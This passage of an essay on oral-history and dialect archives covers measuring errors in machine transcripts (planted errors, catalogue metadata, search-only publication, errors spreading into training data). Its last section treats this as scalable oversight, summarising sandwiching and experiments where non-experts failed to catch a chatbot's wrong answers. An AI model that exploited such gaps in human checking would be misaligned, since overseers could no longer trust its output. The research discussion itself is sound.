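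An older study, *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (Tyers and Meyer, 2021), tested whether someone who doesn't know a language well can correct a machine transcript. Tyers, who speaks Spanish and Catalan and had some familiarity with Portuguese, transcribed 100 Portuguese clips. His transcripts from scratch had a character error rate of 59%. The model's drafts had a rate of 27%, which his corrections reduced to 17%. He could evidently fix many of the model's mistakes, although he couldn't have transcribed the clips accurately himself. In a separate test he had the correct text in front of him, and typing it out took exactly as long as correcting the draft.

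This suggests that students and learners can correct drafts and mark what they can't make out, leaving only the marked passages for the expert. But the Portuguese references were in a standard language. A learner who knows mainly the standard language would probably not notice *kein* in place of *koa*, and so wouldn't mark it.

Reports of enormous time savings from machine transcription usually leave out the time spent checking. Wong and colleagues ran Whisper on their whole collection, 12 hours and 42 minutes of interviews, in five hours. They estimate that this is less than 1% of the time manual transcription would take, but note that it excludes the time needed to verify the transcripts.

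### Testing the people who check

An archive needs to know how many errors its checkers miss. The simplest test uses a list of perhaps 50 dialect words and forms that should occur in the recordings, taken from an old grammar or suggested by the expert. The archive compares how often they appear in corrected drafts and in transcripts made from audio alone. If *koa* occurs 12 times per 1,000 words in the audio-only transcripts and 5 times in the corrected drafts, with similar speakers and topics, the checkers are probably missing more than half of the normalised cases. The Bengali study counts preserved dialect words in much the same way, but to test a model.

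Another test is to plant errors. Somebody changes a few words in the drafts, keeps a list of the changes, and counts how many the checker corrects. If the checker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%. If the checker also finds 30 real errors, the drafts probably contained about

30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

real errors, of which 20 are still there. With only 20 planted errors this is a rough figure. The 95% interval for the catch rate is 39% to 78%, which puts the number of real errors anywhere from 38 to 78. With 60 caught out of 100, the range would narrow to between 43 and 60.

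The calculation works only if planted and real errors are equally easy to see. An archive can get closer to that by planting the model's own kinds of mistake, such as "thank you" in a pause or *kein* for *koa*, and by counting each kind separately. Suppose the 12 caught errors were 9 of 10 inventions and 3 of 10 normalised words, and the 30 real errors were 18 inventions and 12 normalised words:

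| | Planted errors caught | Real errors found | Estimated real errors | Still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented text | 9 of 10 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Normalised words | 3 of 10 | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Total | 12 of 20 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The total rises from 50 to 60, and almost all the remaining errors are normalised words. An archive would know to ask for a second check of dialect forms and not to worry much about inventions.

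Two checkers who work independently can give a similar estimate without planted errors. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 25, and 15 are the same. The second checker has caught half of the errors the first one found, which suggests that the second checker's 25 are about half of all the errors, so the estimated total is 50. This estimate is too low if both checkers overlook the same errors, which is likely with normalisation.

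No one seems to have published a test that plants errors in transcripts to see whether correctors catch them. The nearest is a recruitment test in Mirkin, Jacovi and colleagues' *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017). Fifteen fluent English speakers transcribed the same four speeches. The team compared the results, listened again wherever they differed, and agreed on a final version of each speech. Nine of the 15 candidates matched it with at least 98% accuracy and got the job. The team found that starting from a machine draft could halve the transcription time, but warned that a less conscientious transcriber might leave some of its mistakes in.

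The archive should tell checkers beforehand that it plants errors in the transcripts, or they may feel tricked when they find out. It must also remove those errors afterwards so that its transcripts don't contain text it invented.

### Scoring the results

Archivists without programming skills can compare two transcripts with the Transcript Accuracy Auditor, a free tool by Douglas Boyd, whose work is in oral history. As Digital Omnium's *A New Tool to Measure Machine-Generated Transcript Accuracy* explains, it runs in a web browser and doesn't upload any files, which makes it suitable for restricted interviews. It reports the WER together with a second measure, word information preserved (WIP). If C words match, the reference has N words and the machine transcript has M,

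WIP = (C ÷ N) × (C ÷ M)

*Mia ham koa Geld ned ghabt* and the normalised *Wir haben kein Geld gehabt* share only the word *Geld*, so the WIP is 1/6 × 1/5, or about 3%. Against a Standard German reference, the normalised version has a WIP of 100%.

The default settings suit ordinary interviews better than dialect ones. According to Digital Omnium, the tool drops words such as "um" and "okay" and treats some common variants as the same word before it counts errors. An optional setting also allows small words to be slightly out of place. An archive that wants a linguistic record should turn all of these settings off, although it can leave out time stamps and speaker names. House style still affects the score. When Boyd says "gonna", some services write it that way, but his own centre's transcripts have "going to", so the tool counts the more faithful version as an error.

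The tool needs a human-corrected transcript of the same interview. If the archive made that transcript by correcting one service's draft, the comparison will favour that service, because any mistake the corrector missed counts as correct. A rival service that correctly wrote *koa* would lose a point. Comparisons between services therefore need a reference transcript made from the audio alone.

### Dividing up 40 hours

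The following division is only a suggestion. It assumes that checking a 30-second segment takes two minutes and that transcribing a minute of speech takes 6 to 40 minutes.

| Task for the expert | Hours | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on spellings and a list of dialect forms | 4 | A standard for everybody else's work |
| Check random segments for invented text | 10 | 300 segments |
| Transcribe other random segments from audio alone | 12 | 18 minutes to 2 hours of reference transcript |
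| Check flagged segments | 8 | 240 segments |
| Settle passages that learners have marked | 6 | Depends on the passages |

If the archive also wants to fine-tune a model, it has to decide which recordings people should transcribe first. Mahmudi and colleagues simulated this choice with recordings that already had transcripts, in three languages of Vanuatu. They added whole sessions to a small Whisper model's training data in five different orders and measured the CER after each step. Starting with the cleanest audio gave mediocre results. The best order in the early stages tended to be the one that put sessions with a lot of repetition first, as measured by

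repetition = words spoken ÷ (different words × length of session)

A ten-minute story with 1,000 words, 200 of them different, uses each different word five times on average, which gives a score of 0.5 per minute. If 500 of them were different, the average would be two and the score 0.2. Whisper already handles noise fairly well, but it lacks the vocabulary and spelling of the new language, which it learns from many repetitions of the same words.

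The advantage wasn't completely consistent, and the collection for one of the languages was only an hour long. An archive also can't count the words in a recording that nobody has transcribed, so it would have to guess how repetitive the recording is from a rough machine draft or from its type, such as a folktale with refrains. Repetitive sessions are good for training, but measuring errors on them would understate the error rate because they are easier than the rest of the collection. The random sample used to measure errors has to stay separate from these sessions and out of the training data.

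When deciding which recordings to put first, an archive should consider how long each one can wait, as well as how much it would help train a model. If one of the last speakers is 88 and grew up in the village where a tape was made, that tape should come before one that is more useful for training but that a younger person could transcribe in ten years.

### Volunteers

Volunteers can do much of the transcription when a dialect or language has many speakers, as Scottish Gaelic does with roughly 60,000. In December 2025, the University of Edinburgh launched Opening the Well, a website where volunteers transcribe Gaelic folklore recordings, including 1,500 hours of storytelling, according to its announcement *Volunteers wanted to prepare Gaelic for the AI age*. The transcripts will make the recordings searchable and help train Gaelic speech recognition.

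Opening the Well's *Guide for transcribers* asks volunteers to write exactly what they hear, without correcting grammar or "overstandardising" dialect words. Machine suggestions are off by default. If a volunteer turns them on, they appear word by word in grey as the recording plays, and the volunteer can accept or overwrite them. The guide recommends using the suggestions to save typing but not to work out what somebody said, because a recording that is hard for a person to understand will be even harder for the machine. Professional linguists check every transcript before it goes online.

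Grey suggestions still show volunteers the machine's version before they have written their own. The suggestions may also be less accurate on folklore than on broadcasts. The University of Edinburgh's *Gaelic in the Digital Age* reports nearly 90% accuracy on chat shows, news and current affairs, and lists old fieldwork recordings among the uses the team is still working towards.

Progress depends on more than the number of volunteers. The counter on Opening the Well shows 79 volunteers and 3 hours and 35 minutes of transcribed speech, about a quarter of 1% of 1,500 hours. Michal Měchura, who built the site, thinks the tasks are too long. In Lexiconista's *Six golden rules of crowdsourcing in digital humanities*, he recommends tasks that take a few minutes. Some of the Gaelic recordings take hours, and a volunteer has to finish the whole recording. He also advises crediting volunteers publicly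 and releasing their work under an open licence, so that they aren't working for free on something only the archive can use.

Měchura's site asks volunteers for an honest attempt and leaves the cleanup to staff. Simpler tasks leave more to clean up. At a dialect archive, the staff therefore need to know the dialect at least as well as the volunteers, or they will "correct" the forms that the volunteers preserved.

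Someone also has to clear the rights to the recordings. In its report on the first month, Opening the Well (2025) describes permission checks for each newly requested recording. For one conversation about death omens, the project might have to contact any of the three speakers and two fieldworkers involved, or their families.

### Permission, pay and authority

Some recordings have only one possible checker. Jimmie Barker, the last first-language speaker of Muruwari, recorded the restricted Muruwari tapes in the early 1970s, and his grandson Roy Barker is their custodian. According to *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora for language revival*, Roy Barker had listened to about 40 of the 136 hours in four years, and the rest would take nearly another decade at that rate. An archive can't speed this up by hiring more people, because nobody else has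 the authority to check the tapes.

Timed tests with half-hour recordings show why the software for these tapes saved only 20% of the time. Machine drafts cut the time for transcribing the English by 35%, from 92 minutes to 59, but marking where each language began and ended took about 83 minutes with software and 86 without. A draft with a word error rate of 36% took about as long to correct as one with 14%, so a better model would have saved the archive little time.

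Restrictions also affect sampling. If checkers can hear only cleared recordings, the error rate they measure applies only to those. The tapes a family holds back may well differ from the rest, for instance because they contain ceremonies or private stories.

Pay should depend on hours worked, not on hours of audio. Diarra and colleagues quote American prices of 90 to 180 dollars per recorded hour for English transcription. Their Bambara transcribers, working at home, took 36 hours to transcribe each recorded hour, so the same prices would come to between 2.50 and 5 dollars per hour of work. The team describes its transcribers' pay as fair but gives no rates. The fastest transcriber averaged 66 segments an hour and the slowest 21, perhaps because the slowest had harder recordings or worse power cuts.

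Community checkers need the power to overrule the archive's decisions as well as the model's output. They should be able to reject a draft and transcribe from scratch. Taguchi and colleagues note that members of some communities have preferred to work without machine drafts. Checkers should also be able to say that a passage is private or that the archive's spelling is unsuitable.

Checks that require reading can exclude the people who know a dialect best. Some Ikema speakers find the project's kana spelling hard to read, although speakers of the language use kana more often than the alternatives. An archive can let these speakers work by ear. A staff member plays a segment, the speaker repeats it slowly and explains it, and someone trained in the spelling writes it down. This takes two people's time, but a test that depends on reading would measure literacy as much as knowledge of the dialect.

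### When nobody is left to ask

For a variety without speakers, such as the Creole of New Orleans, an archive can still check anything that depends only on sound. Anyone can hear when a segment contains no speech. A trained phonetician can write down the sounds of a passage and see whether the transcript could fit them. People who know French or English can check any parts in those languages, and an archivist can look up names and places in parish registers and the collector's notes.

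Sometimes the speaker left explanations on the tape. In two recordings from 1969, Jimmie Barker discusses a list of Muruwari words that a linguist published in 1902. The team working on a Muruwari spelling picks out words on the list that seem to contain a particular sound, then searches the English transcripts to find where Barker pronounces them. This gives the team a native speaker's evidence for those words, though there may be none for words he never discussed.

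A speaker of a related variety can suggest readings, but those suggestions also need checking. In the Portuguese test, a trained linguist who spoke two closely related languages got more than half the characters wrong when he had no draft. An archive could measure how reliable its helpers are by giving them recordings of a variety that is equally unfamiliar to them but still has speakers, who could mark the results. That would at least show what kinds of mistakes to expect.

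Without a speaker, nobody can establish the true error rate. Two linguists can transcribe the same passage independently, and their disagreement sets a lower limit. If d measures the changes needed to turn one text into another,

d(A, B) ≤ d(A, truth) + d(B, truth)

If the two linguists' versions differ in 17% of characters, as the Ikema annotators' did, their errors must add up to at least 17%, an average of 8.5% each. This assumes that only one spelling is correct, so the linguists have to agree on the spelling rules beforehand. There is no corresponding upper limit, because both may have made the same mistake. For example, two linguists who know French will both tend to hear French in the dialect.

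Listening can't settle some questions. The French *la police* and the Creole *lapolis* can sound the same, so a phonetician could transcribe every sound correctly and still not know which one a New Orleans speaker meant. A transcriber has to work that out from the grammar of other sentences, such as one in which the speaker puts another article before the whole word. If Turner's discs contain no such sentence, the transcriber can only guess.

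## Labelling, storing and correcting machine transcripts

A guess about *lapolis* does little harm while the transcriber is around to explain it, but twenty years later a reader has only the text and whatever the catalogue records about it. A machine transcript needs a fuller record than a human one because readers can't judge its accuracy by how well it reads.

### What a catalogue record needs

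The record for a machine transcript should give the model, its version, the date and the settings, including the language chosen. The label "transcribed by AI" is of little use to a reader, because two versions of Whisper invented text at very different rates for people who stutter, and filters can change the rate for a single version. At a roundtable described in Numiko's *AI’s role in metadata enrichment for digital collections*, Mia Ridge, a digital curator at the British Library, pointed out that the name of a 2026 version will still help someone reading in 2028, after the technology has changed.

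The record should also give the transcription standard. *SpeechSpectrum*, a paper on how literal transcripts should be, argues that leaving this choice to a system's defaults creates an "accountability gap" (*SpeechSpectrum* (2026) proposes giving users control over it instead). Finally, the record needs to identify the segments a person checked, what they checked them against, and the measured error. This is an example for an invented tape:

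| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recording | Interview with a farmer, Upper Bavaria, 1968, tape 0412 |
| Audio file | 0412_transfer1.wav, 62 minutes |
| Language of the speech | Bavarian (code *bar*), Upper Bavarian dialect |
| Language of the text | Standard German (code *deu*) |
| Kind of text | Machine translation of dialect speech |
| Model | Whisper large-v3, run with OpenAI's software, version 20250625 |
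| Date | 14 March 2026 |
| Settings | Language set to German; no-speech filter at 0.6; no text carried over between segments |
| Standard | Standard spelling and grammar, no hesitations, names unchecked |
| Human check of this tape | 20:00 to 20:30 only; a native speaker transcribed it from the audio without seeing the machine's text |
| Invented text, whole collection | 6 of 300 random segments, 2% (95% interval 0.9% to 4.3%) |
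| Dialect words standardised, whole collection | 38 of 50, 76% (95% interval 63% to 86%) |
| Suitable uses | Search; not quotation, counts of dialect forms or training |
| Version | 2; replaces version 1, withdrawn in February 2026 because of loops |

The error rates come from a random sample of the whole collection, with one segment per tape, so the rates for this tape could be much higher or lower. A reader can also see that the native speaker heard only 30 seconds of it. A record with just "checked by a native speaker" would be true but misleading.

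### What archives record now

In November 2025 Ridge asked a mailing list on AI in cultural heritage whether any standard existed for documenting machine-made transcripts. Stephen McConnachie, who was planning subtitles for an audiovisual collection, knew of none but suggested a guideline from the Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), a group of US federal institutions. The exchange appears in *Documenting AI-created/enhanced records in catalogues/metadata/displays?* (Ridge, 2026).

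FADGI's *Guidelines for Embedding Metadata in WebVTT Files* (2024) covers a common caption format, a plain text file with a start and end time for each passage. Information about where such files came from was often missing or had become separated from them, so FADGI advises putting it at the top of the file itself. FADGI strongly recommends seven fields: the type of text, its language, the institution responsible, an identifier for the recording, the name of the audio or video file, the creator of the text and the date.

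These fields would leave out most of what matters about the Bavarian tape. The language field describes the text, not the speech, so the entry would be *deu*, and a reader might conclude that the farmer spoke Standard German. Software can be listed as the creator, but there is no field for its version or settings. GWU Libraries' *Captions and Transcripts for Audiovisual Material*, which follows the guideline, gives an example that lists the library's special collections department as the creator.

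The guideline has no field for human checks or error rates either. An archive can record both in an optional free-text field. FADGI's example entry for that field is "[quality control] true", which doesn't show whether someone listened to the whole recording or only glanced at the text.

Other labels have similar gaps. James (2025) reports in *Exploring AI uses in archives and special collections* that the US National Archives marks some document transcripts "Contributed by FamilySearch NARA Partner AI / Machine-Generated". Readers can see that a machine made the transcript, but not which model or when. Axiell, which makes collections management software, attaches a disclaimer to each keyword its AI adds. The sample Ridge quotes includes the exact time and a confidence score of 97.85%, but no model name.

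A Pittsburgh speech archive records more precisely what the machine did. Its *Field guide* lists the transcribers of each recording. It has one code for software that only divided the speech into turns and another for software that drafted the words, and only the latter could have put *kein* in a transcript.

The best answer to Ridge's question is a set of fields for recording where a transcript came from, published in July 2026 by a working group of the library and archive network AI4LAM. *Transcript Provenance Metadata Elements, version 1.0* (King, 2026) reports that the set took 18 months to develop. *Feedback requested* (King, 2025), an earlier call for comments, lists the questions that the fields should answer: which model made the transcript, with which settings, whether a person corrected it, and according to what conventions. An archive starting now should use these fields and add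 its own for anything they don't cover, such as the dialect or the measured error. In June 2026, the group was still writing a guide to good practice.

Broadcast archives have the same need. In October 2026, FIAT/IFTA, the international federation of television archives, published papers from a 2025 seminar as *Changing Sceneries, Changing Roles Part XII*, whose preface includes the line "We so desperately need provenance". Half of the book's 14 chapters, including two on Wales and one on Switzerland, carry a note that they are based on transcripts of talks, edited with AI and approved by the speaker. This is a good short label because it covers the source, the machine's part and the human check, although an archive can't ask a farmer recorded in 1968 to approve his transcript.

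The Welsh and Swiss talks offer little help with dialect labels. According to FIAT/IFTA's *Media Management Seminar 2025* (2025), one Welsh talk describes speech recognition for Welsh and English and a subtitling website. In the other, summarised in FIAT/IFTA's *Recordings Vol.6*, the National Library of Wales discusses its new broadcast archive and its need for AI that supports Welsh. The Swiss broadcaster RTS uses a language model to write headlines and summaries of news agency items from their scripts, which involves no dialect speech.

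### Keeping the audio, the text and every version

The audio has to remain the primary record because it is the only evidence anyone can check the text against. Linguists with a better model or a new question can return to the recording and find details that an earlier transcript left out.

Linking each line to its time in the recording makes this checking practical, because a reader who doubts a sentence can hear it in a few seconds instead of searching an hour of tape. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI Transcription for Oral Historians* (Oral History Association, 2026) describes OHMS, a free system that Douglas Boyd designed to synchronise text with online audio and video. For research collections, the international standard ISO 24624 combines time markers with information about the speakers and the recording (iTeh Standards, *Language resource management*).

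Archives can also add timestamps that link old transcripts to their recordings. In *Corpus Creation and Automatic Alignment of Historical Dutch Dialect Speech*, Bentum, Sanders and colleagues (2024) matched about 300 hours of Dutch dialect recordings to transcripts written by hand in spellings that approximate the dialects. Readers can now compare an odd spelling with the sound.

Time links match only one audio file, so the record includes the file name. If an archive finds that it digitised a tape too slowly and makes a new copy that runs 4% faster, a sentence at 50:00 moves to about 48:05. The archive then has to recalculate the times or keep the old copy.

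Archives should save each correction as a new version and keep the old one, because a correction can be wrong. Someone who knows the standard language better than the dialect might change a correctly transcribed "all I growed" to "all I grew", thinking it was a machine error. If the archive also records the person's name and the time in the recording, a later checker can listen to the passage and reverse the change. Readers can suggest corrections too, but the archive should hold these until someone has compared them with the audio.

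The archive also needs to be able to withdraw transcripts in bulk. Suppose it learns that one combination of model and settings loops on tape hiss. If each record contains the model, version and settings, a single query can find every affected transcript. The archive can then remove them from its search index, notify partners who hold copies and leave a page at the old address explaining why, so that anyone who has quoted version 1 can find out what happened to it. Ridge mentions that the same information can also be used to find the transcripts that a newer tool would improve most.

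### How an error spreads

An invented or normalised word usually loses its label when someone copies it. A search page shows one line of the transcript, a historian quotes that line, and the next writer quotes the historian. In the Bavarian dataset, Whisper turned a verb meaning "spread out" into *Ausschwärmer*, "swarmers". A dictionary compiler who found this word in an archive's transcript could enter it as a dialect noun and cite a real speaker and date as evidence.

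Word counts also spread the errors in machine transcripts. The Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision's *Speech recognition* suggests using machine transcripts of Dutch broadcasts to find which words people use most. This works for common standard words, but in normalised transcripts a dialect word would seem to have died out while people on the tapes were still saying it.

Archive material also trains new models. In FIAT/IFTA's seminar programme, William Lamb of the University of Edinburgh describes a "virtuous circle" for Gaelic, in which archive data improve the technology, which then helps annotate more of the archive. In Switzerland, EPFL's *Archive Retrieval & LLM Readiness (Fribourg Patois)* describes a plan to search a library's holdings with a 40,000-entry dictionary of the local patois, build a first collection of texts and recordings, and assess what it would take to train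 a language model on them. These projects could help dialects a great deal, but errors in the archive's transcripts can also pass into the models trained on them, and then into new transcripts.

A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose an archive has h examples of *koa* that people transcribed faithfully and adds m that a machine transcribed, of which a share s contain *kein* instead. As with fine-tuning on partly tidied transcripts, the new model will normally output the more common form, so it switches to *kein* when

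s × m > h + (1 − s) × m, which means m > h ÷ (2s − 1)

With s = 0.75, roughly Whisper's rate on the Bavarian stories, the switch comes when m is more than twice h. Just over twenty hours of machine transcripts would therefore outweigh ten hours of careful human transcripts with the same density of *koa*. The new model's own transcripts would contain only *kein*, and training on those would strengthen the bias. This assumes that the model can't infer from the audio which kind of transcript a clip has. Labels on machine transcripts would let developers leave them out of the training data.

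No published study seems to trace a false word from a speech archive into a dictionary or a new model. The nearest example is a collection of Swiss German parliamentary debates described in *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025). Timmel, Vogel and colleagues transcribed the debates into Standard German with Whisper, had GPT-4o correct the text using the official minutes, and released the result as pairs of speech and text. They describe this process openly, but a model trained on the pairs could still learn errors and changes in wording introduced by Whisper, GPT-4o and the clerks who tidied the minutes.

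The other documented cases involve similar problems in written text. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr began managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia about four years earlier, he first deleted almost everything in it. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Small languages have few people to correct such text. Welsh Wikipedia had 29 active editors in one month, compared with nearly 39,000 for English, according to the National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language*.

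Another parallel is the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy", which has appeared in a number of scientific papers. One explanation, reported in Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds, Elsevier defends its use*, is that software digitising a two-column article from 1959 read straight across from "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call the term a "digital fossil" that AI systems preserve and that is now nearly impossible to remove. Scientists noticed the phrase because it is nonsense, but *kein* would not stand out in this way because it is an ordinary word.

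### Publishing, withholding or using transcripts only for search

The argument for publishing flawed transcripts is that the alternative is often no transcript at all. If an archive waits until someone has checked 1,000 hours of recordings, the last speakers, who are best able to correct the text, may die first. Deaf readers need a transcript of some kind, and US accessibility rules are adding pressure to provide one. James quotes a participant in a working group of metadata specialists who needed AI transcripts "to be good, but not perfect".

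Withholding the transcript also gives less protection than it appears to, because readers who can play the audio online may make their own transcripts, without any label. A European university librarian told Ridge that browsers were offering to transcribe oral history recordings that the library kept behind a login.

The case against publishing machine transcripts is stronger for endangered dialects than for large languages. Suppose a dialect has only 10,000 words of written text. At 7,000 words an hour, machine transcripts of 1,000 hours of speech would add seven million words, so nearly all text in the dialect would be machine-made. A transcript that falsely mentions a crime or illness could also hurt the speaker's family, even if it is labelled as machine-made.

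Archives also have no agreed standard for a "good enough" transcript. The group James describes had not agreed on an acceptable error rate. One of its case studies used confidence scores to decide which transcripts to release without review, and James gives 70% as a possible threshold. That threshold would have released most of the Fongbe transcripts, although native speakers found few of the transcripts they checked acceptable.

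Using unchecked transcripts only for search avoids much of this trouble. The software searches the hidden text and gives the reader a list of times in the recordings, without showing the words it matched. The reader has to listen to the recording, so a name the software invented wastes a minute, and nobody can quote it. The text also stays out of training data, as long as the archive doesn't offer it for download. Broadcasters already find searchable transcripts useful. FIAT/IFTA reports that the BBC has used them to find hidden interviews.

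The weakness of this method is that a search can miss things said on the tapes. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) reports that an AI model reading handwritten prison records from colonial Havana erred mostly by leaving things out, such as the line that recorded a prisoner's death. Speech models invent a good deal, but they also drop passages and garble names. The search page should therefore warn readers that finding no match for a surname doesn't mean that nobody on the tapes mentions it.

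The best default for transcripts that nobody has checked is to use them only for search. An archive can publish a Standard German version for reading once a random sample shows that the translation rarely changes the meaning, as long as every page and download is labelled "machine translation". It should publish a text as a record of the dialect only after someone who knows the dialect has checked it against the audio. Restricted tapes need a separate index that only authorised people can search, since even a list of the times where a search term occurs can reveal that a family's name comes up in a private recording.

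## Overseeing a model whose errors its users cannot see

An archive that lets people search its unchecked transcripts may not get a single complaint for years. Its staff could easily conclude that the transcripts are good. That would be a mistake, according to the following argument:

1. People who can't check a transcript against the speech accept it if it is fluent and correctly spelled.
2. Training makes a model's output fluent and correctly spelled whether or not it matches the audio.
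3. These people will therefore accept faithful and unfaithful transcripts alike.
4. Their acceptance, or a lack of complaints, is therefore weak evidence of fidelity.

The conclusion holds up well, but the evidence changes some of the steps.

### How people judge text they can't check

Nobody seems to have tested how archivists judge dialect transcripts, but readers of machine translation also face errors they cannot see. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Each visitor read four Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures showed the place in the message. Two of the four translations contained errors. Some errors were clumsy English, such as "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others changed the meaning,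 as when a sentence about stepping on letters became "Write letters and signs of many languages".

Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers who tested the material beforehand had spotted the clumsy English. The group with no Spanish had only 63 people, or about 21 for each type of error, so the study could have missed a small effect.

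Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language rely on a translation because they cannot assess it, not because they believe it is right. If so, the first step of the argument is wrong about these people, since they don't even judge by fluency. But this strengthens the argument's conclusion, because their acceptance is even weaker evidence that the translation is right. An archivist who knows Standard German but not Bavarian is probably more like the visitors with some Spanish, and would notice broken German but miss a wrong meaning.

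Fluency still affects trust. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), a review, reports that clumsy wording tends to lower users' trust more than wrong meanings do, even though wrong meanings can mislead them more. In the museum experiment, visitors learned after each choice whether they had picked the right picture. At the end, they rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 among those who had seen harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 where the errors pointed to the wrong picture, and 2.81 where the English was clumsy. The differences are small, but they suggest that errors lower trust only when they are visible or have consequences for the user. Users of an archive's transcript usually can't see that a word has been normalised, and the change usually has no such consequences for them.

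Some checks increase confidence in a transcript without testing its accuracy. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) notes that people often translate a text back into the original language to reassure themselves, although researchers disagree about how sound this is. An archivist who translated *Wir haben kein Geld gehabt* into English and back would probably get the same sentence, but that wouldn't show whether the farmer said it, because the test doesn't use the recording.

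### Whether fluent text is accurate text

A good objection to the second step is that, in a language with plenty of training data, the knowledge that makes a model's text fluent also makes it accurate. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) compared recognisers with human listeners on noisy speech and on speech that software had tried to clean up. Whisper and Parakeet, an Nvidia model, got more words right than the people did in every setting. The paper links this to the models' language-modelling ability and their large, noisy training sets. CTC models did worse on the degraded audio. When noise partly hides a word, the most likely word is often the right one, so a fluent transcript deserves some trust.

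For a dialect, though, the more fluent transcript can be the less faithful one. A Bavarian transcript that changes the speaker's *koa* to the standard German *kein* will look more fluent than one that keeps *koa*.

Fluent English transcripts are trustworthy mainly because most English transcripts are right. Suppose nearly all the sentences in an English transcript and a dialect transcript read well, but 95% of the English sentences are right and only 25% of the dialect sentences are. A sentence that reads well then has about a 95% chance of being right in the English transcript and about a 25% chance in the dialect transcript. An archivist who can't check either transcript can't tell that one is less accurate.

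The second step also fits CTC models less well, because their errors are more often visible.

### How much a lack of complaints shows

How much an archive can learn from silence depends on who reads the transcripts. Suppose n people read a transcript and each has a chance r of noticing a serious fault and reporting it. If nobody complains about good transcripts, Bayes' rule gives

P(bad | no complaints) = P(bad) × (1 − r)ⁿ ÷ [P(bad) × (1 − r)ⁿ + P(good)]

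Suppose half of an archive's transcripts are bad and each has 20 readers. If one reader in five knows the dialect and half of those would report a fault, the chance that a given reader reports a bad transcript, r, is 10%. A lack of complaints then lowers the probability that a transcript is bad from 50% to 11%. If only one reader in 100 knows the dialect, r is 0.5% and the probability falls only to 47%. If no reader knows it, the probability stays at 50%.

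Even readers who know the dialect may not complain, because a normalised transcript can do what they need. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) tested software that transcribes a spoken request and then works out from the text what the speaker wants. With Swiss German speech, the closer a recogniser's output was to Standard German, the better this approach worked compared with other methods (the correlations with the error rate were between −0.94 and −0.99). Similarly, a historian can find the right tape by searching a transcript that contains no Swiss German.

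### Where the measurements come from

Published error rates have a related weakness, because researchers can't count errors in a variety without people who know it. How detailed the results are depends largely on how many such people are available. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) breaks down errors on English from the Pacific Northwest of the United States by individual speech sound and by ethnic group. Its examples include "cot" for "caught" and "neck" for "next".

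The word-by-word check of Bavarian dialects covered only 305 sentences, and the timed test on Ikema relied on two people who weren't native speakers. No measurements seem to exist for the Creole of New Orleans.

Published error rates probably understate how often models make mistakes in endangered dialects. Researchers need speakers and written text to measure errors, and developers need them to train models, so the varieties with published error rates are likely to be among those that models transcribe best. Nobody can tell how large this bias is without measuring errors in the varieties that lack published rates.

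The same gap can exist within a single language. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which adapts a recogniser to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, warns that the average WER can improve while the system stays unreliable for one group of speakers or one kind of recording. Its analysis can therefore sort test sentences by subject, speaker and whether the speech was scripted. Speakers of a small dialect could easily be such a group in a test of a larger language, and the average would hide the system's errors on their speech.

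### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

The archive's problem is a case of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, which means supervising a model on work that its supervisors can't judge directly. Those researchers are mainly concerned with future systems that outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed sandwiching, a way to study this with existing models. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the results. One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French, supervised by people who are fluent in one language and have at most a dictionary for the other. An archivist with a Bavarian tape and an old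 grammar is in much the same position. The archivist is the non-expert, the recogniser is the model, and the dialect speakers are the experts.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simple version of this problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

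| | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. But the experiment was easier than an archivist's task, because participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn when to trust the model. They still sometimes accepted plausible false claims. The results come from only four people per task, after the team excluded one unusually strong participant from each group.

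A later study, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found no such benefit. Its 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting them.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw a model's answers to 48 questions and spent up to about 20 minutes researching each question online. One question depended on which of two Lojban words, *klaku* and *krixa*, means "cry" and which means "scream". The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% when the model also suggested what to look up. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Doing the research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

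Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data. On the exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that participants did well partly by relying on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer otherwise. An archivist who doesn't know the dialect can't use this strategy.

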